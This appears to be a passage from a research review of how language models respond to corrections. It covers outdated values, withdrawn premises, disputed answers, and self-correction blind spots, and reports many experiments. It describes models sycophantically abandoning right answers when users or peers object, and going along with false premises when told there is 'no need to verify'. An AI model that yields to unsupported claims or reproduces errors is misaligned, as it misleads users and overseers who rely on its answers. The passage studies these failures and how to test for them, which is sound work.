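In Pythia, a successful update also may not last. Guo and colleagues tried to repair failed dialogues by replacing the key of the updated value with one from a matching dialogue that the model had answered correctly. This fixed 93% of the failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

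This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra mention from that of the surrounding text, but a second one does. The researchers moved a message that described the old value as history, swapping it with filler and leaving the rest of the dialogue unchanged. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the message was far from the question and 36.7% of the time when it was close. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

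Dokme and Heck found a similar shift without adding a mention. Right after an update, all eight of their models depended more on the user's statement of the new value than on the statement of the old one. Four turns later, four of the models no longer depended more on the new statement, and the other four depended more on the old one.

The researchers also examined simulated conversations in which a model had searched for something the user no longer wanted. They blocked the model's access to the original mention of the old value and ran the search again. This corrected 17 of 28 such errors (61%) in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Blocking unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. The original mention therefore causes many of these errors, but most of the Llama errors remained when it was blocked. The model's own earlier replies,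 which this test did not block, may also have contained the old value.

### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, moving it to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the current and old values in each CICM dialogue. Just before the model answered, they raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones by the same amount in selected attention heads. They adjusted the amount to each dialogue for five models and kept it fixed for two. For comparison, they left the attention unchanged and inserted a message stating the current value just before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 960 dialogues.

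| Model | No help | Attention redirected | Reminder of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed amount) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed amount) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

In the five models where the amount of redirection was adjusted, redirecting attention corrected about 90% of the old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads or positions did not help. The fixed amount worked much less well, correcting only 13 of the 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

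This is strong evidence that attention can control the answer, but weaker evidence that misdirected attention caused the original errors. Shifting attention strongly enough towards the current value might also correct errors that had other causes. This may have happened in Llama, where the repair worked well even though attention had barely differed between right and wrong answers.

As a practical repair, this is limited because the program had to have the right answer before it could direct the model to it. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the dialogues must follow a known format. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, removed the need for a hand-written program by training a small network to detect outdated values and reduce the attention they receive. Accuracy was 97.0% with ten rounds of interference, but the model had only 793,000 parameters, so it is hard to say whether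 the method would work in a model large enough for practical use.

### What newer models have solved

Most of these results come from small or old models, and Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025. Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, handle simple overwriting well. Guo and colleagues tested several models on 36 conversations in which one item had 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of them, even when told to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to check the answers to 50 shorter dialogues, and it gave the correct current value every time.

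Newer models can also act on updated values. In a test of 24 booking and scheduling problems, the requirements changed several times, either in the user's messages or in a log, and the model had to choose the best option under the latest ones. Four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. Every readable answer was correct, and the remaining attempts were cut off, failed or came in an unusable format. The assistants that Chao and colleagues tested did far worse, but the users in those tests never said outright that anything had changed.

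GPT-5 may still have had trouble tracking many values at once. It scored 99.2 out of about 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's 46-category test.

The clearest failures came from long logs in which each change depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding a parcel or a software build. A typical operation moves the contents of slot 9 to slot 8, the contents of slot 8 to slot 15, and so on around a cycle. Some operations don't count because they were aborted or took place in a test environment. The model had to say what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Both were right in all 40 when given a list of the final contents instead of the log.

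This task differs from replacing Tuesday with Wednesday because the log never lists a slot's current contents. The model has to work them out, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. In one failure that the researchers traced, Claude Opus 4.8 worked backwards correctly through 210 moves and then followed the wrong slot. In nine of its 22 failures, the model reached the output limit without answering. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of old-value errors, because with 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item has presumably been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name an earlier item.

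*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recall and tracking. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models found stated facts almost perfectly in inputs of about 512,000 tokens. But when they had to follow balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles or orders in a market, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Both studies stopped the models from running code, which would have made these tasks easy. Neither reports tracking results for GPT-6 Astra or other later models, which may do better.

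### What a user can do

Restating the current value just before the question has the most direct support, since it raised accuracy in all seven models in the table above. It also seems to help with logs. In four trial logs, GPT-5.6 Sol went from no correct answers to four when the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was still wrong about a third of the time when the preceding message contained the answer.

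Repeating the question also helps. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested models that handle text, images and sound on questions whose wording appeared only earlier in the conversation. Repeating the question in the last message raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 57.8% to 98.8% on multiple-choice questions and from 81.8% to 95.2% on open-ended ones. Because the test repeated the question, it is only indirect evidence that restating an updated value helps.

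A reminder to a small model should probably leave out the old value, because a nearby mention of it affected Qwen so much. For example, "The meeting is on Wednesday" is safer than "the meeting is no longer on Tuesday". Wong and colleagues found that people benefit when a correction repeats the error, which seems to conflict with this advice, but their corrections put the old and new claims side by side, while the late message in CICM named only the old one. GPT-4o's results suggest that the wording matters less in stronger models.

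Telling a model to forget the old values does little. In *Unable to Forget*, an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by making the earlier task look finished. They inserted an invented question about the values so far, with an invented answer, and presented the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 updates as it had on 30 to 45 without the inserted exchange.

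A user can also start a new conversation with a clean summary, which removes the old value from the context. The perfect scores on the lists of final contents support this, at least when the summary is accurate. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) provides broader evidence from conversations where earlier turns had pressed a false claim on the model. Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, telling the model to start over or withdrawing the claim restored normal behaviour in only 2. Deleting the earlier conversation did so in all 14, replacing it with a neutral summary in 11, and rebuilding the facts from scratch in 12. An outdated value differs from a false claim, but both stay in the model's context unless the user removes them.

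The summary has to keep whatever still applies. *TRIAD* (2026) tested searches in which users refined their requests over several messages, and found that most of the loss in accuracy came from conversations where users revised an earlier condition. But in all 22 comparisons, models given only the last message did worse than models given the whole conversation, because earlier conditions often still applied. A new conversation also won't help if the assistant reloads the old value from its stored notes.

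Having the model write the summary may help only slightly. Dokme and Heck had five open-weight models list the user's current requirements before each search. This raised the share of exactly correct searches from 31.8% to 35.3%, and about half of the searches that would otherwise have been correct came out wrong. Stronger models would presumably write better summaries, but it is still worth checking them for old values before relying on them.

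## Withdrawing a premise or telling the model it is wrong

Some corrections give the model the right answer, as when a user replaces Tuesday with Wednesday, but many supply no new value. A user may withdraw one of the reasons for an answer, or may only object that the answer is wrong, and the model then has to work out whether to change it.

### Withdrawing one of two reasons

Park and colleagues tested withdrawals in two stages. The model first reads a rule and some evidence and answers a question. The user then withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question. The earlier exchange, including the model's first answer, stays in the context.

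Their candidate-selection task, used as an example earlier, is to choose whoever has priority or, if nobody has it, whoever has the highest score. Each problem has two versions, with two scores swapped between them. In one, B has both priority and the highest score, so the answer should still be B after the user withdraws B's priority. In the other, B has priority but A has the highest score, so the answer should change to A.

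All ten open-weight models answered the first question correctly almost every time. After the withdrawal, in cases where the answer should stand, they kept it 46.7% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models. OLMo-3-7B kept the right answer in 0.2% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 17.1% and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 91.1%.

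The average of 93.1% in cases where the answer should change is also less impressive than it looks, because a model could get all of these cases right by eliminating B whenever the user withdraws B's priority and picking the best of the others. The same method would always fail when the answer should stay the same. Some of the models' explanations fit this pattern. In one problem, a candidate called S lost its priority but still had the top score, 837. Two Gemma models dropped S altogether and chose X, giving its 774 as the highest score.

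The researchers built three more tasks from existing benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first when the models answered immediately and then when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stand: immediate | Answer should stand: with reason | Answer should change: immediate | Answer should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
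| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Tracking a person's location (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| Logic with everyday premises (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logic with artificial rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In the two logic tasks, the correct new answer was always "unknown", so a model could pass the cases where the answer should change by replying "unknown" to every withdrawal. Some models instead mistook the withdrawal for a denial. In one problem, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could not be derived and then answered "false". Doyle warned about this confusion between "out" and "false".

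The location task shows that over-correction is not universal. For example, reports place Mary in the kitchen and then in the garden, and the user then withdraws the second report. The answer should go back to the kitchen. Models that answered immediately got such cases wrong slightly more often than cases where the answer should stay the same.

### What reduced over-correction

Among the methods that need no training, writing a brief reason helped most. In the candidate task, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stand and barely lowered it when the answer should change. The gain varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5%, while Mistral-7B rose only from 5.4% to 9.0%. The study did not test frontier reasoning models, which may well do better.

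Explicit instructions did much less. The researchers told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep the earlier answer if that evidence still supported it. When the answer should stand, these instructions added 3.2 points on average across the four tasks and 8.6 points in the candidate task. General advice to answer carefully added 7.0 points in that task, so explaining what a withdrawal means contributed little.

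Fine-tuning on correct answers to withdrawals helped mainly on the task the models trained on, where accuracy when the answer should stand rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Models trained only on the candidate task gained 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three. The 6.0-point gain, on FOLIO, came mostly from one small Gemma model, and Llama lost 10.8 points there. The training probably taught the models the pattern of each task more than a general way of handling withdrawals.

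The cause of the over-correction is less clear. In the candidate task, when the model answered again, blocking the final token's access to the first answer changed average accuracy by only 0.9 points in cases where that answer should stand. Information from the first answer could still have reached the final token through other tokens.

Models may also treat the repeated question as a hint to change their answer, since people seldom ask the same thing twice in a row unless they want a different answer. If that were the main cause, telling models not to change an answer merely because of a withdrawal should help. A pair of instructions that included this one added 9.4 points in the candidate task, only slightly more than the general advice to be careful.

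### Why the comparison with people is difficult

People who read about the warehouse fire kept using a claim after it was withdrawn, whereas most of these models abandoned a conclusion they should have kept. The two kinds of experiment measure different things, so this difference does not show that models are immune to the continued influence effect.

The warehouse experiments count how often people draw on the withdrawn cause. They have no version in which another fact still supports the same conclusion, so they could not have detected over-correction in people. The candidate task makes persistence unlikely because its rule provides a fallback once the priority disappears. In the warehouse story, withdrawing the paint and gas leaves the explosions unexplained, and if the model-updating account is right, people keep using the error because of that gap.

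### False statements that models go on using

Errors do persist when a false statement is part of the task. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave eight models 400 maths questions with plausible but false equations. They made each equation by changing a number, an operation or the order of the terms in a correct one. They looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without the false equations, to separate the equations' effect from the model's inability to solve the question.

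By default, the models followed the false equations 41.75% of the time. When instructed in the system prompt to correct any misinformation, they still followed them 31% of the time. They made an accurate correction in 48.25% of cases, a faulty one in 34.75% and none in the rest. The instruction made the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempt far more corrections, but nearly all were wrong, and its accuracy fell.

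GPT-4o-mini did best. Compared with matched controls, the false equations lowered its accuracy by 12.4 points without the instruction (from 98.0% to 85.6%) and by 7.9 points with it (from 96.1% to 88.2%), so about 64% of the loss remained. But the prompt never identified the false equation, which made it closer to a general warning than to a retraction. A user who points to the error should get better results.

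Feng and colleagues also forced Llama models to make a valid correction at different points in their reasoning. The correction helped most in the first tenth of the steps, presumably because later steps had already built on the error. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that began with a correction. When also given the instruction, the fine-tuned model scored 95.7% whether or not the prompt contained false equations. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

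Newer models show a related problem when the user wants a finished piece of work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. The model pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. But when they made the same request as part of a literature review, with a set format and no content allowed beyond their outline, the model presented the 2008 debut as fact.

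The researchers tested eight models on 300 false premises and report that each model went along with between 19% and 90% of the premises it corrected in a plain question when those premises were part of a task. These figures overstate how often a single request goes wrong, because the researchers tried up to ten framings of each premise and counted it if the model went along with any of them. With one combined framing, the rate among six of the models ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.1's rate was 90% with up to ten framings and 30% with the combined one.

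Instructions that discouraged extra commentary increased acceptance of false premises more than anything else in the framing. With a mild version, GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% of the false premises. A stronger version, which added that there was "no need to verify the basics", raised this to 61.0%. *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman et al., 2025) also reports that prompt framing systematically changes whether models correct misinformation.

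Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally and fail only when they select a response. Their best evidence is behavioural, since the same model gives the right date when asked plainly. The internal evidence is weaker. Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words similar probabilities in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96. But the words were the same in both, so the correlation would probably be high even if the model had not detected that they were false.

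Asking Qwen3.5-9B for a fact-check led it to correct only 20.5% of 134 false premises it had missed. Adding a "correction" signal to the model's internal states raised this to 58.2%, but lowered its accuracy on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

In these experiments the model should have corrected the user, but the result also matters when a user corrects the model and wants to check that the correction worked. A model that gives the right date when asked directly may still put the wrong one into a document.

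Models can also correct errors they should reproduce. *Harmful Factuality*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes models that replace false statements in a source with true ones, which makes the output true but misrepresents the source. A user who wants a false statement left alone, for example in a quotation, needs to tell the model so.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

A user can also dispute an answer without mentioning any premise. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) studied a version in which other agents object. Four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw the answers of six simulated peers, in short messages such as "I go with (B)", and answered again.

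In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, an increase of 47.3 points. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, an increase of only 18.8 points.

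Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the peers gave no reasons, so their agreement could make a model doubt a right answer without helping it solve a question it had got wrong. Qu and colleagues compare this with the finding that correcting people without an explanation often fails. The second is that the questions the models first got wrong were probably harder.

The choice of baseline seems to explain more of the gap than either. The baseline had three votes for the right answer and one for each wrong answer, so it already encouraged helpful changes and discouraged harmful ones. This left less room for peers who all gave the right answer to improve the results. A better comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong. On these, peers who agreed on the right answer were nearly as persuasive as peers who agreed on a wrong one, with 51.5% of answers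 switching to the peers' choice, compared with 56.8%.

The asymmetry also varies between models. It was reversed in Mistral-7B, where correct peers added 15.5 points to helpful changes and wrong peers added 9.6 to harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The paper's title is therefore stronger than the data support, but the experiment does show that these models were poor at telling good objections from bad ones.

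Labels such as "team leader" had a similar effect. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the models switched to the peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

Asking for reasoning made the models less likely to change their answers. When all the peers were wrong, it reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made helpful changes less common. Asking the models to reflect and revise reduced harmful changes to 41.2%, but it also reduced helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right. Reasoning had a large benefit in the candidate task, but there the models reasoned only after the withdrawal. In the peer experiment, they also reasoned before their first answer, and that reasoning stayed in the context, where it could support a wrong answer as well as a right one.

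### Flattery or updating

When a model gives up a right answer because a user disagrees, researchers usually call it sycophancy and attribute it to training that rewards agreement with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the user's approval matters less than this explanation suggests. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of new information, and in their view sycophancy is a case where the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

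One study tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, by adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer to questions that the models could answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the stated accuracy of its source increased. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

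The researchers also told the model either that the user would read its answer or that only a private grader would, and this made little difference. That is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please the user, but both versions of the prompt also told the model that its score depended only on correctness, which may have weakened any such attempt. The test also can't show where the habit came from, since training on human approval could have taught models to give users' claims too much weight no matter who reads the answer.

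Shapira and colleagues found stronger evidence that yielding to users and accepting good corrections share a mechanism. In two small open-weight models, they looked for weights that helped the model give in to users but mattered little for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models then gave in less and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

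Frontier models show the same trade-off. In a test where half the suggestions were true and half were false, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A model that accepted every true suggestion and no false ones would adopt 50%. Among suggestions from credible sources, Sonnet must therefore have accepted at least 96% of the false ones, and Opus at most 54% of the true ones.

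A model can sometimes be reasonable in accepting a false suggestion, because it can't know in advance that a usually reliable source is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps estimate how much an objection should change the model's confidence in its answer. The new odds that the answer is right equal the old odds times the probability that the user would object to a right answer, divided by the probability that the user would object to a wrong one.

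Suppose a model is 90% sure its answer is right, or odds of 9 to 1. If the user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection should lower the odds to 9 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.25 to 1. The model should still be about 69% sure and keep its answer. If the user objects to 95% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones, its confidence should fall to about 32%. If the user objects to every answer, the objection provides no evidence, and the model's confidence should stay at 90%.

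In practice, a model rarely has information about how reliable a user is, and Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's claim deserves. "Updating" seems the better description of what the models do, although they often do it badly. A model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a correction was right; Sonnet 5 would probably have agreed even if the correction had been wrong.

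### Wording a withdrawal and testing it

The experiments suggest some ways to word a withdrawal, although nobody has tested them together. The user should identify the exact statement and say whether it is false or merely unsupported. It probably also helps to say what still applies. For example, the wording "Withdraw the claim that B has priority. B is still a candidate, and all the scores stand" addresses the mistake the Gemma models made. The user can add that the answer may or may not change, and ask for a brief comparison of the remaining evidence before the answer. It is best to leave out a request for "no extra commentary" until the model has dealt with the correction.

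If the user is disputing an answer instead, it makes sense to give the reason or the source so the model has something to check. However, a credible-sounding source will also make the model more likely to accept a mistaken objection.

To test whether a model handles withdrawn premises correctly, an overseer should use one case where the answer should change and one where it should stay the same. The withdrawal should be identical in both, and only the remaining evidence should differ. For example, a model might have to recommend the supplier that guarantees delivery by Friday or, if none does, the cheapest one. The overseer withdraws the guarantee, once when the recommended supplier is also the cheapest and once when a rival is cheaper. To test disputed answers, the overseer can object once to a right answer and once to a wrong one. The model should pass only if it gets both cases in a pair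 right, because a model that changes its answer after every correction would still get half of the cases right.

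## Getting a model to correct its own answer

Often nobody knows where an answer is wrong, or whether it is wrong at all, so the user can only ask the model to check its work. The model then has to find any error without a new value, a withdrawn premise or an objection to guide it.

### Why an error carries forward

A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on what is likely to follow the text in its context, including its own output. Suppose it writes "17 × 6 = 112" while adding up a bill, when the right product is 102. In most training text, a worked solution keeps using the figures it has already reached, so the most likely next line uses 112. A correction such as "no, that should be 102" is rarer, and so less likely. The final total and the explanation then both fit the wrong product, and someone who checks only whether the steps agree with each other will miss the error.

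An error can also make new errors more likely. If a model got each step right with a fixed probability p, it would complete t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, this probability falls to one half after about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that p falls as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier mistake in the total did not count against later turns.

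To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long conversations, but not with errors in them. Given a correct history, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in a prompt also leads it to continue a pattern of mistakes.

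### What reasoning models changed

Once a model has made something up, the text that follows tends to be consistent with it. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing, as Tsui (2025) recounts in *Self-Correction Bench*. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes did worse.

Later, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection and correction separately in three older models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A DeepSeek model, the most accurate of the three, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. It had initially answered 94% of the problems correctly, so its few errors were probably harder to fix.

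Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. A model that makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it still gets the reward, while one that reasons consistently from its mistake to a wrong answer does not. This training seems to have made a large difference. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 of the running-total task held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. But their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have been ignoring the errors instead of correcting them.

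Reasoning models still don't recover from every error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models. They still recovered only 23.0% of the time on one set of visual puzzles, and ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models partway through problems they could all solve, and found that even a change of style could impair recovery. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that alterations do more damage when they come early.

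### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. Tsui designed a benchmark to distinguish between the two. In the simplest example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." The model gave the correct answer, 2, when the wrong answer was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when the same words began its own reply.

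The blind spot is one minus the ratio of a model's accuracy when the error is in its own output to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. At 0%, the model is equally accurate in both cases, and at 100%, it never recovers from the error in its own output. Across 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output and let the model continue.

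| Type of question | Error in user's message | Error in model's output | Error in model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths with a planted mistake | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths with a mistake from a real model solution | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word suggests an error without identifying or locating it, so the models must already have been able to find and fix many of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own output, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

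However, every question in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Few commercial models let a user write part of the model's reply, which limits where the trick can be used and which newer models can be tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which did allow it, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The 64.5% is also a poor guide to how often models could fix their own mistakes in ordinary use, because most of the errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to produce the right answer for the rest.

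### What causes it

Tsui's main explanation is the training data. In five widely used collections of training examples for ordinary assistants, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on" that mark a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers for training usually submit the polished version, so those answers rarely show a writer catching a mistake.

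Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Nearly all the examples came from subjects other than maths, but accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own output. A small part of the reduction came from worse performance when the error was in the user's message. Accuracy there fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also lowers the measured blind spot because it is based on the ratio between the two accuracies.

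Models can also become more likely to reject a false claim in their reasoning when a copy of it is labelled as coming from elsewhere. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They repeated the test with a second copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In one model, a second copy labelled as the model's own thought barely increased rejections, so drawing attention to the claim by repeating it was not enough.

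But the number of correct final answers hardly changed. Without the new label, the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so an overseer who counts only explicit admissions would miss many successful corrections. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had not rejected the claim unprompted. The percentages therefore describe these hard cases, not ordinary use. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the claim every time under every label.

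Tsui's models more often ended with a wrong answer, perhaps because nobody had asked them to check anything and some had already finished their reply. Whether text is labelled as the user's or the model's own also explains part of this. When Tsui shifted Llama's internal state in the direction that distinguishes a user's text from the model's own, accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, still less than half the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in that direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

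### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a more general explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. At each step, a matrix describes how a disturbance changes on its way to the next step, and multiplying these matrices gives its effect over the whole text. The size of the product's largest eigenvalue, written ρ, indicates whether disturbances eventually grow or fade. The theory predicts a blind spot if ρ is at least 1 and none if it is smaller. It also predicts that a word like "Wait" will trigger correction only if its strength κ, a number between 0 and 1, satisfies

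κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This condition fails in the cases it is meant to cover. When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with even a slight effect should cure the blind spot. For Llama-3-8B, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31, which gives a threshold of about −0.13. To show that the theory accounts for the effect of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot. The proof has a related problem, since it derives that κ must be below the threshold and then concludes that κ must be above it.

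The theory also doesn't convincingly explain why it should matter whether the user or the model made an error. Either way, the error is a series of tokens in the context, and the proof assumes without justification that the two cases start from different conditions.

Petrova and Vejsiu's experiments don't support their explanation either. They report an uncorrected blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but their separate figures for those models average about 36%. The 64.5% is exactly the average Tsui reported for a different set of 14 models. Petrova and Vejsiu also call their improvement over earlier methods "consistent with the +0.5–2% guideline for theoretical papers", but there is no such guideline for measured results. Training data remains the better explanation, because changing the data changed the models' behaviour.

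### Whether the model "believes" its answer

Sometimes a model withdraws an answer without anyone asking it to. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied this in three open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters. They kept only wrong answers that the model itself contradicted in a separate conversation. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton", but gives her correct birthplace when asked for it separately. Yang and Jia put each wrong answer back at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The models withdrew between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions.

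When the model in Yang and Jia's tests didn't withdraw a wrong answer that it had the knowledge to reject, it seems in most cases to have represented the answer as true while writing it. They trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions, and treated its reading as the model's "belief" at that moment. The probe was poor at predicting whether the model's answer was right but much better at predicting whether the model would withdraw it. This is evidence against another explanation, that the model represents the answer as false but doesn't correct it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* proposed something similar for false premises in a user's request.

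The models withdrew more than 70% of all their answers, including right ones, when Yang and Jia pushed this internal signal towards "false", and almost none when they pushed it towards "true". This is good evidence that the signal helps to control withdrawal, but pushing it towards "false" for every answer only replaces persistent errors with over-correction.

Fine-tuning was more selective. On one set of questions, it raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B withdrew from 25.8% to 84.5%, while the share of withdrawn answers that were wrong fell from 90% to 78%. The signal also predicted more accurately whether an answer was right.

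Some models also fail to withdraw an answer because they stop writing too soon. Llama stopped immediately after the answer 74% of the time on that set. Adding the word "is" forced it to continue and raised withdrawals from 25.8% to 57.4%. On the other set of questions the same word made no difference, and Qwen2.5-7B rarely withdrew its answers even though it rarely stopped right after them. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often withdraw answers.

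### Reviewing the answer in a fresh session

Pasting an answer into a new conversation makes the model's own output part of a user's message. If the blind spot were the main obstacle, this should help a great deal. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. The model produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Song compared a review in the original session, a second review in that session, a review in a fresh session with only the finished piece, and a review in a fresh session with both the piece and the original request.

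| Review | Planted errors found (%) | Reports that matched a planted error (%) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

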